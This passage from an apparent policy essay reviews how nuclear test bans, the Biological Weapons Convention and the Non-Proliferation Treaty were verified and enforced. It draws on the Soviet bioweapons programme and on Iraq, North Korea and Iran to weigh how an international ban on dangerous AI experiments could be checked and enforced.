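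In February 2026 the United States alleged more specifically that China had secretly conducted a muffled nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. China called this "entirely unfounded" and accused the United States of inventing an excuse for its own nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026).

The CTBTO first replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that day. Floyd later added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, but said the data were not enough to identify their cause. An American official put the magnitude at 2.75, which is consistent with a small earthquake. If the hard-rock formula holds for such small events, it is also consistent with about five tonnes of explosive packed tightly in rock, or 300 tonnes muffled about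 twentyfold.

The American government may have unpublished intelligence, but the public evidence does not establish a violation. An inspection soon after the event might have helped, because a team could have looked for a cavity and for radioactive gases, most of which decay within weeks or months. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty that would have allowed such an inspection. A coalition that postponed inspections until every member had ratified its AI ban could likewise detect a suspicious signal and have no right to visit the site.

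The United States and China have at least been "quietly holding talks" about China's growing arsenal amid American doubts about its compliance with the test ban, according to a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). *WSJ*, the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва's summary of that report, adds that officials had met on the sidelines of gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. They discussed new ways to verify compliance and planned another round of talks for October.

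China also suggested that the two countries visit each other's nuclear facilities, according to a CNN report cited in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Reuters could not confirm the report. The Chinese news site Guancha reports that the officials also discussed visits to test sites, but the contacts were informal and had produced no agreement. Kimball has called for similar measures at former test sites, and in 2023 the head of the NNSA offered to let other countries bring radiation detectors to American experiments if they allowed the same at theirs.

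On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off chemical explosives, with no nuclear material, in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect muffled tests. Scientists recorded the explosion with seismometers, infrasound sensors, electromagnetic sensors and tracer-gas samplers. The data should help make secret tests harder to hide. But Chinese scientists have little reason to trust an American formula derived from American rock, just as Soviet scientists had little reason to. A joint experiment at Lop Nur and in Nevada would be more persuasive.

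### Why have states held back?

The prospect of detection discourages nuclear tests mainly because of how other countries might respond. India, Pakistan and North Korea announced their own tests, since a country that wants to deter its enemies usually wants them to know that its bombs work. If the United States tested openly, Russia and China would know within minutes and could soon follow. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports a consensus among the specialists he consulted that other countries would then test too, and could catch up with American knowledge. This response is close to the grim strategy, with almost no delay in detection. The threat to respond is also credible, because a country that answers with an underground test puts few people in immediate danger and learns something useful.

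The United States has little need to test. It can simulate explosions on supercomputers and check the simulations against its records of 1,030 tests. The directors of its weapons laboratories have advised every year since the 1990s that the country does not need to resume testing. In the terms used by Downs and colleagues, the ban is fairly shallow for Washington. The timing of the moratoriums also fits this explanation. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration, which was developing new warheads, refused despite a good deal of public sympathy for the Soviet move, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The lasting moratoriums came a few years later, when the Cold War was ending and both countries wanted fewer new weapons.

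Having little need for more tests is a weaker explanation for China, which stopped after 45 tests, and weaker still for India. India said that one of its 1998 explosions was a hydrogen bomb, but K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped to run the tests, said in 2009 that its yield was well below what was intended. The Indian government disputes this. If he was right, India has a strong technical reason to test again. It has never signed the treaty, yet it has kept to a voluntary moratorium for 28 years. Its civil nuclear trade partly depends on that moratorium, because the suppliers that opened trade with India in 2008 relied on its promise not to test.

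India's case suggests that the norm against testing restrains governments, though partly because other governments penalize tests. France also cut its final series from eight planned tests to six after worldwide protests. The Security Council, which is often divided over other weapons, repeatedly imposed sanctions on North Korea after its tests. The norm may also explain why China and Russia deny the American accusations instead of claiming a right to test, even though the alleged tests would not break any treaty in force.

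The most plausible account combines these explanations. The leading powers stopped testing when they had little left to learn, and the norm and the monitoring network then discouraged anyone from starting again. That sequence would be difficult to repeat with AI. The nuclear powers gave up testing after more than two thousand explosions, whereas a ban on the most dangerous AI experiments would have to come before anyone had run them. Developers also could not replace a forbidden training run with a computer simulation, because fully simulating the run would require performing the same computation.

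## How have bans fared when forbidden research looks like permitted research?

A nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but a germ weapons laboratory looks from the outside like any other microbiology laboratory. Even a visitor inside may be unable to tell the difference, because researchers need much the same equipment to develop a vaccine as to develop a weapon. A ban on some kinds of AI research would have a similar problem, since the people, chips and code that produce a permitted model could also produce a forbidden one.

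### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 and has nearly 190 members. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or transfer biological weapons, but they may study dangerous microbes for medicine or for defence against attack. As with chemical weapons, whether the work is legal depends on its purpose. The convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

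Britain, which proposed the treaty, wanted it to ban weapons research and provide for on-site inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they negotiated the final text. The Soviet Union would not consider on-site inspections until 1986 or later, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. The United States could accept a treaty without them because President Nixon had already ended the American weapons programme in 1969, which also made the treaty shallow for the United States in the terms used by Downs and colleagues.

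The Biological Weapons Convention would have required much deeper cuts from the Soviet Union, which ignored it. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Besides five military facilities, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on these weapons under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which was supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 70,000 people.

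Historians do not know why the Soviet leaders wanted a biological weapons programme. They may have doubted that the Americans had really stopped theirs. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the American programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that this made no difference. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, his book with Raymond Zilinskas is less certain and allows that the trick may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. Without inspectors, the United States had no good way to prove that it was complying.

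### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals that was closed to foreigners. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. That October, an émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported rumours of a germ accident. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then re-examined satellite images from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19.

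The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He was sceptical. Most of the reports were second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. The US government had also accused Soviet allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia, but investigations that Meselson took part in found no good evidence of this. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk.

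The Soviet account was false. In 1992 the Russian government finally let Meselson's team into the city, and the team plotted where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone that ran from the military site to the southern edge of the city, parallel to the direction of the wind just before the outbreak. Livestock had died farther along the same line. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the military facility.

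Even this did not prove that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, because it permits defensive research. Meselson thought the amount released was small enough to have come from such research, while American weapons experts thought it must have been far larger. American officials, who had probably been wrong to suspect Soviet cheating on nuclear tests, were right about Sverdlovsk, but their evidence was not good enough to persuade a careful sceptic.

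### Fourteen years, then a defector

Proof of the programme came in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain and described it. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for more than fourteen years. In the earlier repeated-game example, seven periods of guaranteed secrecy were enough to make cheating worthwhile even for a patient state.

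This secret lasted, although Stigler's arithmetic suggests that one shared by thousands of people should get out quickly. If 70,000 people worked on the programme for fourteen years and only one senior insider defected, the rate was about one defection per million person-years. The formula assumes that each person has a small, independent chance of revealing the secret, but the Soviet state could lower everyone's chance at once by controlling foreign travel and telling many employees only the cover story. A large forbidden AI project would probably be much harder to hide in a country where engineers can resign, emigrate and talk to reporters.

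The programme continued after it was discovered. President Bush did not mention it when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Malta that December, when they had the future of Germany to discuss. The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990 (Hoffman, 2010, *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*). Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between then and July 1991 when senior officials unsuccessfully pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze's talking points for one meeting included "We have no biological weapons." Western experts toured several sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

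Soviet officials also lied to one another. Gorbachev knew that the programme existed and denied it to Western leaders, but his own military habitually misled him about it. So a president could sign an AI ban in good faith and still have a defence ministry or laboratory that continued the banned research.

In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, told Bush that the American accusations were true. Yeltsin had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak. CISSM describes this as the only time since the Second World War that a superpower has admitted to totally violating an arms control treaty. Yeltsin banned the programme by decree but left the officers who ran it in their posts. After more scientists defected, the United States and Britain pressed Russia into a three-way agreement on visits that September.

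By April 1994, Western experts had visited five sites under the agreement, none of them military, according to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament. A later answer in Hansard shows that the officials who were meant to agree on rules for visiting military sites met only twice. The talks ended in 1996, and the three main military laboratories remained closed to visitors. Russia officially went back to denying that the Soviet programme had ever existed.

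For a coalition, the years after 1989 are more worrying than the years of secrecy. The United States and Britain had good evidence and considerable influence, but they complained only in private because they also wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on other things. American and European programmes that paid to convert the civilian institutes to peaceful work achieved more than the protests did, and also gave outsiders access to the institutes.

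### The protocol of 2001

In 1994 the convention's members set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By spring 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, members would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, received some random visits, and accepted an investigation if another member made a serious accusation.

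On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amendments could fix it. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. Fixing either problem would have made the other worse, because inspectors who could search more thoroughly would also learn more secrets. American drug companies had lobbied hard against routine visits.

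That September the New York Times revealed that the US government had several classified defence projects of its own. In one, officials had built a small germ production plant to see whether anyone would notice. The government considered the projects legal because their purpose was defensive, but a foreign inspector who found the plant might have concluded that it was illegal.

European supporters of the protocol replied that imperfect inspections would still make cheating riskier. The theory of repeated games gives them some support, since an 11 per cent chance of detection in each period was enough to deter cheating in the basic example. But that example assumed that a cheat would suffer when caught, and the Soviet Union had suffered very little. Several other governments also disliked parts of the draft, but it failed because the United States opposed it.

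Later attempts to judge compliance have gone badly. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running illegal laboratories. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that the convention's members met that September and could not agree on whether the allegations had merit. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation, and only China voted with it. Most diplomats thought the charges baseless, but the convention provided no neutral body to investigate them and issue a finding.

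Another working group has been discussing compliance, verification and five other subjects since 2023. After a session in August 2026, it had only five days of negotiation left. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but were still divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials. When the group met again on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Dando and Whitby (2025) think rapid improvement is unlikely and expect any serious attempt to need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals.

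### What inspectors may see

Mahley's two complaints fit a general theory of why states so rarely limit their weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models one state that could arm in secret and another that wants to make sure it does not. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much about the inspected state's other secrets that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or outbuild it.

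Let h be the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, q the chance that inspectors catch a failed attempt, and k the cost of trying. Let S be what the two sides save between them by keeping the agreement, and G how much better off a successful cheat is than one who gets caught. In simplified form, cheating does not pay if

d(h + q(1 − h))S ≥ dhG − k

The left-hand side is the most that a cheat can expect to lose, since the agreement ends whether the work succeeds or inspectors find it. Solving for q gives the weakest inspections that will do:

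q ≥ (h(G − S) − k/d) / ((1 − h)S)

Suppose that d = 0.9, S = 1, G = 5 and k = 0.09. If secret work has a 5 per cent chance of success in each period, inspectors need an 11 per cent chance of catching it. The required chance of detection rises to 33 per cent if the chance of success is 10 per cent, and to 88 per cent if it is 20 per cent. A short breakout time therefore requires very intrusive inspections. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 50 per cent chance of detection, an agreement is possible when the chance of success is 5 or 10 per cent, but not when it is 20 per cent.

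Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections could expose cheating and nothing else, the two sides could always find an acceptable deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In their model, arms control fails because of the other information inspectors pick up.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. The fear was reasonable, since American intelligence reportedly penetrated the UN inspection team. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles turned out better. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled for narrower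 access, and American engineers devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a useful further test of Coe and Vaynman's theory because they do not examine the convention itself. The theory predicts that states will not reach an agreement they cannot verify, yet states signed this one. The theory does correctly predict what a strongly tempted member would do under such an agreement.

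In a 2023 study, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked which technologies make the problem worst. They looked at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to get closer when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, and the table gives examples.

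| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships: limits checked mainly by each side's own intelligence |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe place five technologies in the bottom right corner, which they call a dead zone, and the only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention. The lack of agreements on some of the other technologies proves little, since governments never much wanted to ban, for example, military motor vehicles. The chemical industry is also enormous, yet it accepts inspections. The study attributes this partly to the limited military role of chemical weapons and partly to rules that protect trade secrets.

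They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and suggest that governments regulate how states use it instead of what they build. That forecast is about military AI. A ban on dangerous experiments would apply to armies and companies alike, so inspectors would need to tell forbidden training runs from permitted ones, not military runs from civilian ones. Under a ceiling on compute, that distinction would depend on a run's size. But data centres contain many commercial and military secrets, so inspections could still reveal too much. Research on better training methods would be almost as hard to police as biology, because a small forbidden project may look just like a small permitted one.

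Coe and Vaynman mention the blunter option of banning the civilian version as well. Between the world wars, governments could have made tanks easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, but giving up civilian cars and trucks would have been absurd. An AI coalition could likewise ban very large data centres. Inspectors would then only need to check whether such a data centre existed, but everyone would lose the useful work it could have done.

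### When scientists hold back

Biologists have also restrained themselves without a treaty. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules, and laboratories that broke them could lose their NIH grants.

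The pause lasted only seven months, and few scientists had much reason to break it, because academic biologists gain credit by publishing and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed it. The later rules came under more pressure because scientists had more to gain by breaking them. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used biological material that the authorities had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. Genentech, a new company, won the race to make human insulin in 1978 using a gene that its partners had built chemically, a method the rules barely covered.

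Soviet scientists also came to Asilomar, while their government was building up Biopreparat to apply the same new techniques to weapons. A scientific norm could restrain researchers who wanted their colleagues' respect, but not a secret state programme.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. Researchers widely regarded this as unsafe and unethical, and Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade it but set no criminal penalty. Several American scientists had heard of his plans in private, but none had made them public. He Jiankui revealed the violation himself because he wanted recognition.

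A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and two colleagues received shorter sentences. China then added a specific offence to its criminal code, with a maximum sentence of seven years. No international body compelled it to do either. The Chinese government had authority over him and little reason to protect him, since the experiment had embarrassed the country and gave it no advantage over its rivals. Separate national bans could work this way for AI, but only in countries whose governments do not want the forbidden result. Commercial interest may also weaken the norm against creating edited babies. By 2025 several American start-ups were openly working towards them, while scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium.

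Scientists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but all known life uses the same form of each main type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to make them and funders not to pay for the work. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

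No treaty bans mirror life, so for now restraint depends on researchers and their funders, who still have to decide where to stop. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the tools for producing them would also bring a mirror cell closer. Still, very few people have a strong reason to build one, because a mirror bacterium could endanger its maker and chemists can produce the useful molecules without it. The warning about mirror life also came before any company had much to lose. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would come after companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and many of the steps towards superintelligence are profitable in themselves.

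## What happened when states set on nuclear weapons defied the rules?

Hardly anyone has a reason to build a mirror bacterium, but several governments have badly wanted a nuclear bomb, or at least the ability to make one quickly. Iraq, North Korea and Iran all promised not to build nuclear weapons, then broke the rules meant to keep them to that promise.

### An unequal bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because they tested one before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire any. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five nuclear states promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and any member can leave on three months' notice.

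Enforcement has three stages. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report any inconsistencies they find, the agency's board of 35 states votes on whether to refer the case, and the UN Security Council decides on any penalty. No state has a veto on the board, but five have one in the Council, and they are the same five that are allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. Kennedy was warning about what would happen if diplomacy failed, and many of the countries he had in mind may never have wanted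 a bomb very much. But nine is surprisingly low, because the technology has become far easier to obtain since 1963.

### Iraq's real programme and its imaginary one

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad that Israel thought Iraq would use to make plutonium for bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Iraqi scientists and studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack turned Iraq's hesitant effort into a determined secret programme, although it also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route.

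IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre about twice a year during the 1980s, checked the declared material and found it in order. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium by a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. In practice the inspectors looked only at what Iraq had declared, so they never entered those buildings.

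Inspectors discovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The Security Council, which had authorised the war to free Kuwait, ordered Iraq in April 1991 to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and to admit inspectors everywhere. That September, Iraqi soldiers trapped one team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents about the bomb project. Iraq may have been within a few years of building a bomb. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, in states that choose to accept it.

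Inspectors dismantled what remained of the Iraqi programme and left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. With no inspectors in the country, Western intelligence agencies came to believe that Iraq had restarted the programme. Iraq readmitted the inspectors in November 2002, and over three months the IAEA made 218 visits to 141 sites. On 7 March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The aluminium tubes that American officials had described as centrifuge parts were probably for ordinary rockets, and documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

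The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. They had failed to win the Council's approval and argued that its earlier resolutions already authorised force. In 2004 American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

In 2003, international inspectors reported that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. They were right, and most of the UN Security Council was unwilling to go to war on the evidence it had. The United States, the strongest state in the system, trusted its own mistaken intelligence over the inspectors' findings and invaded, and no other state could stop it.

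### North Korea, caught early

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it had probably made more than it declared. American satellite photographs also showed two sites where it seemed to be hiding waste from the separation. The IAEA asked to inspect the sites, but North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

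Detection therefore worked within a year, more than a decade before North Korea tested a bomb. The board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. In June 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor. But Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties.

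The two countries made a deal that October. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, with IAEA inspectors monitoring the freeze, and the United States promised fuel oil and help obtaining two reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

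The board had referred the case again in February 2003, but the Council took no action. China, which supplied much of North Korea's food and fuel, feared its neighbour's collapse more than the bomb. The Council imposed sanctions only after the test, and tightened them repeatedly until 2017. By then North Korea had a working arsenal, which outside experts now put at around 50 warheads. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October. They can still publish evidence, but they can't make Russia or China act on it.

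### Iran and the reversed veto

An Iranian exile group revealed in August 2002 that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to PBS, while Iran insists that its nuclear work has always been peaceful. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favour.

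In a 2015 agreement with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and unusually close monitoring, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The Obama administration estimated that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year.

The negotiators also found a way around the veto. If one of the parties complained of a serious Iranian violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's friends could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. An AI treaty could copy this rule, with penalties that start automatically unless the members vote to stop them.

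President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. He objected that some of the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles. A year later, Iran began to exceed the limits in stages. In February 2021 it stopped giving inspectors the wider access that the Additional Protocol provides. In June 2022 it removed the monitoring equipment installed under the agreement, and IAEA (2025) concluded that the agency could never fill the resulting gap in its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges.

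On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, the day Israel started bombing, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel called the attack "pre-emptive" and said Iran was closer than ever to a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said that week that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

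Britain, France and Germany then used the reversed veto. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted. The sanctions returned nine days later. The rule stopped Russia and China from blocking the sanctions, but it could not make them carry the sanctions out. Both maintain that the three European countries never validly triggered the mechanism, and in early 2026 the Council had to outvote them 11 to 2 before it could hear a briefing on the sanctions, according to the UW Law Library's *UN Sanctions on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026).

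American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, saying they wanted to change the Iranian regime as well as strike its nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). A conditional ceasefire followed in April. An initial deal in June would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026), but fighting resumed. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said Iran would return to diplomacy if Washington accepted seven demands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands*.

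### What inspectors can see now

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller site. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors got into only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. They have never visited the new plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is.

The biggest worry is the uranium. Natural uranium contains nearly 140 atoms of the common, heavier kind for each atom of uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. At 60 per cent enrichment there is less than one. About 99 per cent of the work of getting to weapons grade, usually taken as 90 per cent, is already done. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the bombing began in June 2025. The agency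 counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form as roughly enough for one bomb, which gives

440.9 × 0.60 / 25 ≈ 10.6 bombs

if Iran enriched the material further.

Nobody outside Iran can say for certain where this uranium is, or whether it survived. Some of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, and the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance in commercial satellite images. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, thought in September that Iran had probably not recovered the material (FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026)). A truck could carry the whole 60 per cent stock, which would fit in a couple of dozen cylinders.

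On 9 September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and FDD expects them to oppose new penalties. Iran's government replied that it had kept inspectors out because of the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA answers that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances.

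Iran was obstructing the International Atomic Energy Agency long before the bombing, and had failed for years to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Even so, inspectors had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running, but it also ended the inspections that tracked what they had produced.

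### Seeing, agreeing and acting

| | Did others see the breach? | What did they agree on? | Who used force, and on what authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | No | Nothing until Iraq had lost the war over Kuwait | Israel in 1981, on its own; a large coalition in 1991, authorised to free Kuwait |
| Iraq in 2003 | There was no active programme | Inspections, but not war | The United States, Britain and a few allies, without the Council's approval |
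| North Korea | Yes, in 1992 | Sanctions, after the 2006 test | Nobody |
| Iran | Yes, from 2002 | Sanctions, then the 2015 agreement | Israel and the United States, without the Council's approval |

In the 1980s other states did not detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. They clearly saw North Korea's and disapproved of it, but did not act in time because at least one of them considered each effective penalty worse than a North Korean bomb. They detected Iran's programme, agreed on a response and acted together for about twelve years, until the United States abandoned the response even though it was working. Better inspectors could have helped only with Iraq.

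Iran, Iraq and Libya also show that compliance does not guarantee a reward. Iran was respecting the limits when it lost the promised benefits in 2018. Saddam Hussein no longer had a nuclear programme when he was overthrown in 2003. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, surrendered his programme in 2003, and rebels killed him in 2011 after a NATO air campaign that the Security Council had authorised to protect civilians. North Korea's government has cited Libya as a reason to keep its bombs. Punishing compliant states does almost as much damage as failing to punish cheats. In the earlier example with false alarms, doubling a compliant state's chance of losing the agreement in each period, from 10 to 20 per cent, raises the detection rate needed from 31 to 51 per cent.

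### Bombing as enforcement

The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Many lawyers would extend self-defence to cover force used to stop an attack that is about to happen, but few would extend it to force used to stop an enemy from building a weapon it might have later. The IAEA's member states have resolved more than once that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law.

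The practical results of attacking reactors have varied. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, did not retaliate and, as far as anyone knows, never rebuilt it. The project depended on that one building, which Syria could not easily replace. The 1981 attack on Iraq also hit a single reactor, but Iraq had the money and scientists to try another method.

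Iran's programme was much harder to destroy by bombing because it was large and partly underground, and thousands of engineers knew how it worked. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* calls the American and Israeli attacks illegal. It accepts that they set the programme back but argues that they cannot remove Iran's ability to build a bomb. FDD counters that the attacks kept Iran from getting one. FDD may be right, since Iran has not tested a bomb, but Iran did not test one in the years when inspectors were watching either. The attacks have also strengthened the Iranians who want to leave the treaty. Lawmakers submitted a bill to do so in September, according to Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

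### The countries that stopped quietly

South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, as the United States was withdrawing some of its troops, and arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. American officials threatened to withhold financing for a civil reactor and warned that the whole alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. Taiwan gave way to similar pressure in the 1970s but later resumed suspicious work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been passing information to the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor.

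These cases are less famous than Iraq or Iran because the threats worked. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in a 2014 study that since the late 1970s, when American sanctions against proliferators became credible, countries that depended on the United States have mostly not started weapons programmes. The countries that did start them had little trade or aid to lose. This fits Thompson's point that visible sanctions are a biased sample, and it makes the treaty's record look better than it does from the three famous defectors alone.

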